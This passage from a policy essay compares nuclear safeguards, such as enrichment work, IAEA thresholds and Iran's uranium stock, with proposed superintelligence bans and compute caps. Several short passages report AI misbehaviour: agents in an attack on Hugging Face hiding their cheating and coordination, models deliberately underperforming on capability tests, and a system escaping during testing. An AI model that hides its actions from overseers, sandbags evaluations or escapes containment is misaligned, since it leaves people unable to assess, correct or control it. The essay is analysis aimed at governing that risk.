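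According to the IAEA's glossary, one technical reason for higher values is to allow for material lost during conversion and manufacturing. Those losses may explain why the plutonium figure is larger than the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, but they can hardly explain an eightfold difference. A better defence of the present values is that a state making its first bomb would probably choose a simple design that needs more material, though this defence weakens as knowledge of bomb design spreads.

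Moore's explanation is mainly financial. He estimates that if the agency halved the plutonium figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. Its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, so any change becomes a political dispute.

More visits would not solve every problem, because measurements are imprecise. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities at the present value and 80 at the proposed one. Inspectors already rely on cameras and seals at such plants to make up for this. A lower significant quantity would reflect the danger more accurately, but the agency would miss its goal more often.

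### The work of enrichment

The 20 per cent line has a basis in physics. A bomb made from uranium enriched to 20 per cent would need several hundred kilograms and would be very hard to deliver, and the amount needed grows quickly at lower enrichment. But uranium at 19.75 per cent behaves almost exactly like uranium at 20 per cent, even though the significant quantity is three times as large below the line.

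A line based on what someone could put directly into a bomb also says little about how close a state is to having bomb material. For that, the useful measure is separative work, the effort that a plant must put into separating the isotopes. Engineers calculate it with a function that assigns a value to uranium in which a fraction *x* is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

An enrichment plant divides its feed into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called tails. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

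work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

*P*, *T* and *F* are the weights of the product, tails and feed, and *p*, *t* and *f* are their fractions of uranium-235. If the weights are in kilograms, the answer is in separative work units (SWU). Because no uranium is lost, F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.3 per cent, a plant needs about 225 kilograms of natural uranium to produce 25 kilograms of fuel enriched to 4 per cent, which contains 1 kilogram of uranium-235. The remaining 200 kilograms are tails. The value function used to calculate enrichment work is 2.92 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, which gives a total of 132 separative work units (SWU). The table gives the same calculation for other enrichment levels.

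| Enrichment of product | Natural uranium per kg of uranium-235 in product | Separative work per kg of uranium-235 in product | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 223 kg | 127 SWU | 59% |
| 4% | 225 kg | 132 SWU | 62% |
| 20% | 240 kg | 192 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 242 kg | 209 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 242 kg | 214 SWU | 100% |

The early steps of enrichment take most of the work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment there are 24, at 20 per cent there are four, and at 90 per cent there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235.

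A country that makes its own power-station fuel has therefore done more than half the work of making bomb material from the same uranium. By the time it reaches the legal line, it has done nine-tenths. Drafters could have put the line at 10 or 30 per cent, but no level separates peaceful from military enrichment, because both use the same machines and take the same work to reach a given level.

The 20 per cent line is still useful because laboratories can measure enrichment precisely, most power stations need uranium enriched to a much lower level, and a state that crosses the line has to explain why. Some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, so a state sometimes has a good explanation.

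### Export lists

Article III of the NPT also allows states to export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, only if the recipient accepts IAEA inspection of the material. A committee of exporting countries published the first list of such equipment in 1974. People call it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the inspection requirement.

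Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, credits India's test with leading the United States and other countries to create several control regimes. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior American officials, listed common policies among the main suppliers as one way to limit proliferation. Sixteen countries formed what Shaker calls the London Suppliers' Club, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and released their guidelines in 1978.

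The words "especially designed or prepared" refer to the maker's purpose, which an engineer can often infer from the equipment. For example, the rotor of an enrichment centrifuge is a thin, precisely balanced tube that spins at very high speed, and it has little use outside enrichment. The rotor is on the list whatever the buyer intends to do with it.

Other entries use measurements. Under the IAEA's rules for reporting exports, graphite counts as nuclear grade if its impurities are equivalent to less than five parts per million of boron and its density exceeds 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre. A state must report exports of it when the amount meant for reactors in one country exceeds 30 tonnes in 12 months. Pencil makers also use graphite, and a supplier can check every part of this entry except the intended use.

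The trigger list left out much of what a secret programme needs. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought ordinary industrial equipment for its nuclear weapons programme. The suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list for dual-use items, such as strong steels, carbon fibre, precision machine tools and fast electronic switches. Exporters may sell these to a factory or hospital with a licence, and officials must consider who will use them and for what.

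Iraq's later purchases of aluminium tubes show how hard that judgement can be. The tubes were strong and wide enough to be on the dual-use list. In 2002 the CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy thought they were better suited to artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, the rocket explanation proved correct. The tubes' listing drew attention to them but did not show what they were for.

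### The limits in the Iran deal

The NPT does not limit how far a state may enrich uranium or how much it may stockpile. Iran accepted both limits in 2015 in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an agreement with six major powers. For 15 years it was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process.

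An enrichment limit alone would have let Iran accumulate tonnes of fuel with 59 per cent of the enrichment work already done. The 300-kilogram stockpile limit prevented this. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the compound's weight, so 300 kilograms contains roughly 203 kilograms of uranium, of which 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235. Even if Iran had recovered all the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, it would have had less than a third of a significant quantity, the IAEA's figure for one bomb.

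These limits did not depend on Iran's purpose either. They would have barred Iran from holding 400 kilograms even if it sincerely planned to fuel a new power station. The other parties did not have to believe Iran's claim that its programme was peaceful, because the limits were meant to give them time to respond if the claim was false.

Section T of the agreement's first annex dealt with the problem that Foster had described, the work that precedes a bomb. It named activities that could contribute to designing one:

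- using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- developing systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, if they suit a nuclear device;
- developing special cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, if they suit the development of such a device;
- developing neutron sources driven by explosives, or specialised materials for them.

Iran could ask the agreement's Joint Commission to approve the detonation systems, cameras and X-ray equipment for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. Scientists who study conventional explosives, for example, use similar cameras. The agreement allowed no exception for the computer models or the neutron sources. Section T, which had no expiry date, so settled in advance some of the arguments about what counts as manufacture.

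Section T was much harder to verify than the limits on uranium. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder and analyse its contents, but a computer simulation leaves little for them to find. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the head of the IAEA, said that the agency's tools for checking Section T were limited. Russia disputed that the agency had any authority to check it, and the United States insisted that it did. The list of banned activities still gave governments a specific rule to cite if intelligence services or defectors provided evidence of a violation.

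### Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium

The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed its limits the following year and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to that level, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and the agreement is defunct.

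IAEA inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material, according to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The highly enriched uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

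According to the agency's table, converting highly enriched uranium in a pure compound into bomb parts takes one to three weeks. Inspectors have not seen this stock for more than a year. Conversion may take longer than the table indicates, since it assumes factories that Iran may no longer have. To enrich the uranium to 90 per cent first, Iran would need a working enrichment plant, but a small one would be enough. Producing one significant quantity from 60 per cent uranium, with tails of 20 per cent, takes about 62 SWU, compared with 5,360 SWU from natural uranium.

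This makes one enrichment plant at Isfahan especially important. Iran declared it in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it, and the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the country's other enrichment plants. The IAEA says it is increasingly concerned about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock remained near the plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

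Iran denies that it wants a bomb, and possessing uranium enriched to 60 per cent does not by itself break Article II of the NPT. That level is far above what power stations use, so it is reasonable evidence of an interest in weapons, but it is also consistent with wanting something to bargain with. Britain, France and Germany say that United Nations resolutions requiring Iran to stop enrichment came back into force in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China reject their validity.

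The complaint about inspection is clearer. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its nuclear obligations, the first referral in 20 years. The board did not have to prove that Iran had built a device or intended to. Iran replies that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and the agency calls the situation unprecedented. Article III contains no exception for a state under threat, though Iran's fear for its sites is understandable after two wars. Nobody outside Iran can confirm that the uranium is still in peaceful use.

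In September, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station but no other site. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded full access. If the inspectors return, they will have to find the material, measure it and compare the result with their last figures from before the bombing. A shortfall of 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, less than a tenth of the stock, would be one significant quantity.

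## Defining superintelligence as an object banned whatever its purpose

The NPT forbids nuclear explosives whatever their purpose, and supporters of a ban on ASI want a similar rule. MIRI's draft treaty, ControlAI's British bill and the American bill all define ASI by what a system can do, and none exempts an ASI built for a good purpose.

### Why the builder's aim would not matter

The argument for banning superintelligence whatever its builder's purpose is that the builder could lose control of it, even if a bad outcome is not certain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the American bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times. If builders cannot tell which will happen, their good intentions do not make the project safe.

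None of the three definitions requires the system to be uncontrollable, so a system that could defeat an army but always obeyed its owner would still be illegal. Supporters can reply that such an owner would have more power than any government could check. A drafter who disagreed could limit the ban to systems that their developers cannot reliably control, but then every developer would claim to have control, and inspectors would have to disprove those claims.

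Banning an object also loses whatever good it could do. For nuclear weapons, that loss was small. A controllable ASI might be worth far more, so the loss from banning it depends on whether anyone could learn to control one. MIRI's preamble leaves room for this by aiming to prevent ASI "under present conditions". The American ban would be permanent, and Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to act again to reverse it. A scheduled review would allow the ban to be reconsidered without letting each developer judge its own purposes.

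### The wording of the definitions

Under the American bill, a system is ASI if it passes either of two tests. The table's wording of both tests comes from the sponsors' press release of 23 September 2026, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. The other definitions come from the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website and from ControlAI's bill.

| Text | What makes an AI system superintelligent |
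|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article II | "Superhuman cognitive performance" so great that the system "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" |
| British bill, clause 3 | The ability to seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police |
| American bill, performance test | It "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" |
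| American bill, power test | It has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", for example by overthrowing the federal government |

The press release simplifies the bill's power test. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The difference matters for a program that can design a deadly virus but do nothing else. Such a program might have the capabilities to destroy humanity if a terrorist used it, so the press release could be read to cover it. But it could not plan and carry out an attack, so it would fall outside both the bill's power test and MIRI's definition.

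### Better than which humans

The performance test is the broadest of these definitions, but its breadth depends on whom the system has to beat, and the press release does not name a comparison group. Suppose testers agree on 100 mental tasks, and a system beats the average adult at 85 of them, a typical professional in the relevant field at 55, and the best specialist at 20. If "most" means more than half, the ban covers this system when the comparison is with average adults or typical professionals, but not when it is with the best specialists.

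The result also depends on how testers divide mental work into domains. If they count algebra, geometry and statistics as separate domains but raising a child as one, a system strong in mathematics will exceed people in more domains.

On a loose reading, the test may cover systems that people already use. Current assistants translate, write code and answer exam questions better than the average adult. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and people were soon arguing about whether the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Roll Call describes AGI as theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning, and superintelligence as AI that goes beyond it. The sponsors' original phrase, "match or exceed", would therefore have banned AGI as well. The later wording starts just above AGI, so a legal system could still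 be only slightly less capable than a banned one, and breaking the ban is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors could fix much of this by naming the comparison group and listing the domains in a schedule. Whether a system met the definition would then depend on its test scores. People would dispute how the tests were designed, but that would still be better than leaving a jury to decide what "most domains" means.

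The definition should keep another early phrase. The 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities, but the later press release omits these words. Without them, a company might keep a model just below the banned level of capability and supply the missing software separately, much as a state might store a bomb in two pieces. The phrase needs a limit on how long the modification would take or how much it would cost, because almost any model becomes more capable with enough extra training.

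An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would instead have the government test advanced systems and assess ASI, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill's definition of ASI includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. Testers can time how long a system runs unattended, but a thermostat also does so for years, so autonomy is useful only alongside a measure of what the system achieves.

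### The power to defeat a government

MIRI's definition is the narrowest, because hardly any system that people would call dangerous could destroy humanity. Clause 3 of the British bill is much wider than it first appears. It does not use the word "superhuman" or require the system to act on its own, and clause 2 counts any system as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Read literally, clause 3 could count a missile as an ASI if it adapts its course to a ship's defences, because such a missile could neutralise part of the Royal Navy and seriously damage British security.

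A court would probably reject that reading. In *MacDonald v Dextra Accessories* (2005), the House of Lords accepted that the choice of the word defined can help to explain an ambiguous statutory definition. The word "superintelligence" would count against including missiles, because nobody uses it for them. The bill would still be safer if it stated the limit itself instead of leaving it to judges.

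Clause 3 also leaves open whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one, though Parliament could settle this with a few words. A program that reliably hid fraud from the police would be much less alarming than one that could defeat the army, the government, the intelligence services and the police together.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* offers a tighter definition, written for a proposed change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system must be able to do all three, and the word "autonomously" excludes the missile if a human crew chooses its target. Clause 3 could likewise require a system to have every listed ability and to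 act autonomously.

A treaty could not simply replace "the United Kingdom" in clause 3 with "any state". Some states have no army and only a small police force, so a system that posed no threat to Britain might count as ASI because it could overwhelm one of them. MIRI avoids this problem by referring to humanity as a whole, which leaves out a system that could conquer a large country but not destroy the species.

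All definitions based on power have another difficulty: power depends on circumstances. The same model might be helpless on an isolated computer but very dangerous with access to money, networks and laboratories. It might also be harmless as a single copy but not as a thousand copies working together. Axios reported that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A definition should therefore cover what the model could do with the access and number of copies that an owner could realistically give it. Otherwise a developer could argue that a model is legal as long as it stays disconnected.

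### Proving the power before the disaster

Testers cannot safely let a system try to destroy humanity to see whether it can, so they have to test smaller abilities, such as breaking into a mock network or planning a long project, and infer what the system could do with all of them together. They can overestimate a system that passes every small test but cannot combine the skills, or underestimate one that understands it is being tested and deliberately does badly. The system could also escape during the test, as happened in OpenAI's.

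Researchers still understand the model's internal workings poorly (*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express), so testers cannot yet settle the question by studying them.

Criminal courts make the problem worse because they require a high degree of certainty. Clause 9 of the British bill makes it an offence to deploy or operate an ASI, so a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system met clause 3. If experts put the chance that it did at 30 per cent, the jury should acquit, even though no sensible regulator would let the system keep running.

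A drafter could lower the standard of proof by borrowing the words "cannot be excluded" from the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity. An AI treaty could ban any system for which independent experts cannot exclude the power to defeat a government. This would solve the problem of proof, but the ban would again be too broad, because experts may be unable to exclude that power for any highly capable general model. Such a rule would suit an order to stop work, which a regulator can withdraw after further tests, but it would not justify a long prison sentence.

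The remedies in the two bills also depend on officials acting early. Clause 17 of the British bill requires a court to order the destruction of the models after a conviction, and the American department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Under the bills' definitions, such a system might be able to overthrow the officials trying to destroy it. Destroying it could work if it was switched off or had not yet been connected to anything, but this is a poor plan for a system already in use.

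### What the nuclear negotiators could rely on

The NPT's negotiators could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because they understood the physics well enough to know what one was. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and the reaction grows if on average more than one of them splits another atom. Engineers could use this to calculate whether a particular design would explode, but no equation relates an AI model's size, data and training to its ability to defeat an army.

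Some supporters of a ban think AI has a similar tipping point. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar as saying that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If each version could produce a better successor faster than the last, the process would grow like a chain reaction. But nobody knows what level of ability would start this process or how long it would continue, so drafters cannot yet use it to set a legal threshold.

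The negotiators could also point to existing bombs. MIRI's annotations mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which was even more direct because it listed the ships to be scrapped by name. No ASI exists to put on such a list, but a treaty could name existing models that its members accept as safe and forbid anything substantially more capable. The treaty would then need a reliable way to compare new models with the named ones.

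The third supporting condition was that inspectors could count uranium and plutonium without having to recognise a bomb. Training a large model requires many specialised chips, so this condition may partly hold for ASI. This is the most promising part of the comparison, and most of the detail in MIRI's draft concerns it.

An ASI ban has one advantage over the NPT, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. No state has an ASI, so a ban could apply equally to all of them, and a country in India's position could not complain of discrimination. But the ban would also have to work better than the NPT. MIRI's notes credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but list India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as countries that acquired the weapons anyway. The notes compare a single ASI in a state outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange.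 If that comparison is right, an ASI ban would have to prevent every such case.

### Relying on controls over earlier stages

Defenders of these definitions can reasonably reply that if the law stops developers well before they reach ASI, nobody will have to prove that a finished system meets the definition. The definition can simply state what the treaty is meant to prevent, and enforcement can rely on limits that inspectors can apply. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* takes this approach by also forbidding activities that "materially advance" towards ASI. Article II adds that later articles, which contain the limits on training, chips and research, set out the full scope of dangerous activities.

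The reply works only if the earlier limits can be applied without deciding what ASI means. Inspectors can apply MIRI's ceiling on training compute this way. The British bill is weaker here because it defines its precursors by reference to ASI. Under clause 5, for example, a skill must be "indicative of proximity to an ASI system". If ministers and courts cannot agree on what an ASI is, they will also disagree about what is close to one. The bill reduces this problem by naming four skills, but any skill added later would have to meet the vague condition.

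The earlier limit in the American bill is temporary. Stan reports that the pause on advanced systems would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Officials would have to tell a lawful advanced system from a forbidden ASI, and the broad performance test would begin to have practical effect. The department would have to either set rules that stop development at some measurable stage before ASI or apply the statutory definition to every charter application.

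Even in MIRI's draft, the core definition affects where the training limits are set. The treaty's agency may raise or lower them, and it can judge whether a limit is low enough only by estimating how likely a system trained within that limit is to become an ASI. The members do not need a precise definition for this, but they must roughly agree on the danger. A government that thinks of ASI as a very good research assistant will want different limits from one that thinks it would end humanity.

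### What the American government now calls super intelligence

The word "superintelligence" became less useful in September 2026. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would use "super intelligence" for AI in general, saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams quotes him as promising to "only encourage superintelligence". The next day, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, and Casar complained that Trump wanted to encourage something that could kill countless people, but Casar and Trump were using the word for different things. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) says Trump was trying to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

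A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so "Super Intelligence" in federal documents now includes spam filters.

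The order does not change any law or bind private companies, and the American bill would still use its own definition. But the order required the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, a deadline that passed on 28 November. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the proposal had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the current definition of AI. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public.

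On the day the deadline passed, Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. The commission regulates financial markets, so it could at most affect what companies write in documents such as reports to investors. Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reported this as a rule for the whole country.

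Confusion over the term "superintelligence" could do more harm in a treaty than in a statute. Courts and governments interpret a treaty's words by their ordinary meaning unless the parties intended a special one. If an American president promised to prevent "super intelligence" without defining it, other states might reasonably ask whether the promise covered everything the United States now calls by that name or only systems that do not yet exist. An accused company could also quote the executive order. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order presents today's frontier systems as the start of "a new era of Super Intelligence". Drafters can avoid most of this confusion by giving the forbidden system a plain label, such as "prohibited AI system", and relying only on the definition to establish what the label covers.

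### Whether there is a distinct object to ban

Some critics think no wording will help, because ASI is not a real category. The magazine Persuasion published Andrea Miotti's case for a treaty, and later a reply by a writer with decades of experience in computing. The writer argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue, and covers many separate abilities that may not be measurable. On this view, a machine that passes the bar examination has mainly shown that it can recall the law, and is not necessarily fit to practise it. The writer concludes that there is no point at which AI in general overtakes people in general.

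This is a strong objection to the American performance test, which assumes that someone can add up human and machine abilities and compare the totals. It is much weaker against definitions based on power. A system that could disable an army would be dangerous even if psychologists never agreed on what intelligence is, and even if it was bad at music. A system's powers can be uneven too, but a government can decide which powers no machine may have.

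The writer also doubts that AI could improve itself without limit, arguing that programmers have used software to write better software since the earliest high-level languages, and that nearly all real processes eventually reach a point where they can't improve further. AI probably does have a limit, but that limit could still be above the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Any limit on chess programs, for example, is far above the best human player. None of the definitions requires unlimited improvement, so a system could meet them after a short burst of progress or after decades of ordinary research.

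The writer's third argument rejects the idea that AI systems will develop goals of their own, and adds that users can now read a chatbot's deliberations while it works. If people could always see and correct what a system was trying to do, its builder's purpose would matter again, and a rule against misuse might be enough without an object ban. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against assuming that they can, because Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The agents were still pursuing an assignment people had given them, so the attack is clearer evidence of a failure of control than of AI systems developing their own goals.

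The writer would support some regulation, including a clear international statement against using AI to design deadly viruses, and government standards and independent experts to test the more powerful systems. Because the same systems might design a universal vaccine, the writer would ban the harmful use and allow the technology, as the general purpose criterion does.

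## Whether computing power can play the part of fissile material

Inspectors could enforce a treaty on ASI without recognising a finished system if they could count something that every dangerous project needs, as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. The usual candidate is computing power, meaning both specialised AI chips and the computation used in training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states that the goal of such controls is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

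### Training as enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the production of AI models with that of enriched uranium. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and further processing produces low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Each chain depends on a hard-to-produce input that governments can regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same comparison and adds that outsiders can detect and monitor a large data centre much as they can a nuclear power station.

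Supporters of these controls argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, the three properties listed in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and engineers can count the operations. There are also few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the printing machines those processors require.

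The comparison with uranium is inexact, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges, because uranium is the material being processed, while chips do the processing. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and training compute is more like separative work, the effort a plant puts into separating isotopes.

A laboratory can analyse a sample of uranium and estimate how much work went into enriching it. An inspector who has a trained model's file can count the model's parameters but can't tell how many examples the developer trained it on, and so can't calculate the training compute. Inspectors therefore have to monitor the chips during training or trust the developer's records.

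### MIRI's tiers and their nuclear counterparts

MIRI's draft treaty sets limits on training runs and on clusters of chips. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed | A site using no more than one effective kilogram of material, which faces lighter rules |
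| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; the revised draft also requires inspectors' written approval | Low-enriched uranium that a state declares and inspectors check |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Enrichment above 3.67 per cent under the 2015 Iran deal |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Further enrichment of uranium that is already partly enriched |
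| Running a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored building | An enrichment plant under inspection |

The ban above 10²⁴ FLOP has no counterpart in the NPT, only in the Iran deal, which limited enrichment in a single country.

The limit on post-training, the further training of an existing model, has the closest nuclear parallel. Someone who downloads a powerful model starts with most of the work done, like a plant that starts with uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Scher and colleagues set this limit lower because many models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP are already public. A treaty could stop people from making large modifications to these models, though not from using them.

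They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They expected models trained below the limit with the methods of that time to be safe, and wanted some margin in case training methods improved. The earlier draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the same ceiling but starts regulating developers at 10²¹ FLOP.

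The cluster rule also has to cover owners who split their chips between buildings. Under the MIRI draft, chips in different places count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. The revised version adds a limit on the chips' total memory to make it harder to spread one training run over many small groups of chips.

### What is left after training

The plutonium in a warhead is in one place, and a state that wants ten warheads needs ten times as much plutonium as it needs for one. Training an AI model produces a file that anyone who has it can copy without repeating the training. OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If each of its roughly 120 billion parameters takes up one byte, the file is about 120 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

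Nuclear inspectors rely on accounts of fissile material, in which a shortfall suggests that some has been diverted. Similar accounting would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that little can be done once a developer has openly released a model, and that further training can cheaply remove its safeguards.

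A control on compute therefore has to work before or during training. If inspectors miss the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, a state may get one bomb, but a model from a single missed training run may be copied to any number of people. To cover this, Miotti's draft also bans possessing or using systems trained above the ceiling, which would make the copies illegal but would not help anyone find them.

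Two physical facts partly make up for this. A model does nothing until someone runs it, and running thousands of copies of a large model takes many chips, which inspectors can look for. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, while plutonium-239 lasts for thousands of years. A secret stock of chips would lose much of its usefulness within a decade, unless better training methods let the old chips do more.

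### What a fixed cap permits as methods improve

The most serious problem with comparing computing power to fissile material is that better methods reduce the amount needed. Improved bomb design has reduced the material needed for a nuclear weapon, but only slowly and within physical limits. The 1 kilogram of plutonium that the Natural Resources Defense Council proposed as a significant quantity is about a sixth of the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, and that reduction took decades. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability may fall by the same factor in a year.

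Suppose that the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap permits a model as capable as one that would have needed this much compute at the start:

equivalent compute = cap × *g*ᵗ

With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the result after three years is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at an annual factor of 3 and 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a factor of 6. The table also shows how low the cap would have to be after three years to keep permitted capability at its starting level.

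| Yearly improvement | What a 10²⁴ cap permits after 3 years, in starting-year FLOP | Cap needed after 3 years to hold capability constant | Time until 10²² FLOP buys what 10²⁴ did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |
| 20 times | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years |

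The last column shows when the reporting rule would also fail. At sixfold improvement, it would take less than three years before a developer could match today's largest permitted run without telling anyone, because the run would need less than 10²² FLOP and fit on an unmonitored cluster.

Scher and colleagues also conclude that if the compute needed to build dangerous AI falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls threefold too. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one after three years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

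Enrichment has also become cheaper, since modern centrifuges use far less electricity than the plants of the 1940s. But producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent still takes the same separative work, because that work depends on the isotope concentrations rather than the machine. Faster chips are like better centrifuges, and a cap on total operations remains effective as chips improve. It does not account for new methods that reduce the number of operations needed. MIRI's draft therefore has to restrict research as well as training, whereas the NPT did not have to restrict research. If the research ban worked, the factors in the table would be much smaller.

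### How fast methods are improving

Scher and colleagues' figure of threefold yearly improvement comes from a 2024 estimate for language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, but its data are consistent with anything from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

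C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the training method. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average from comparisons of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The value of *b* for leading models rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

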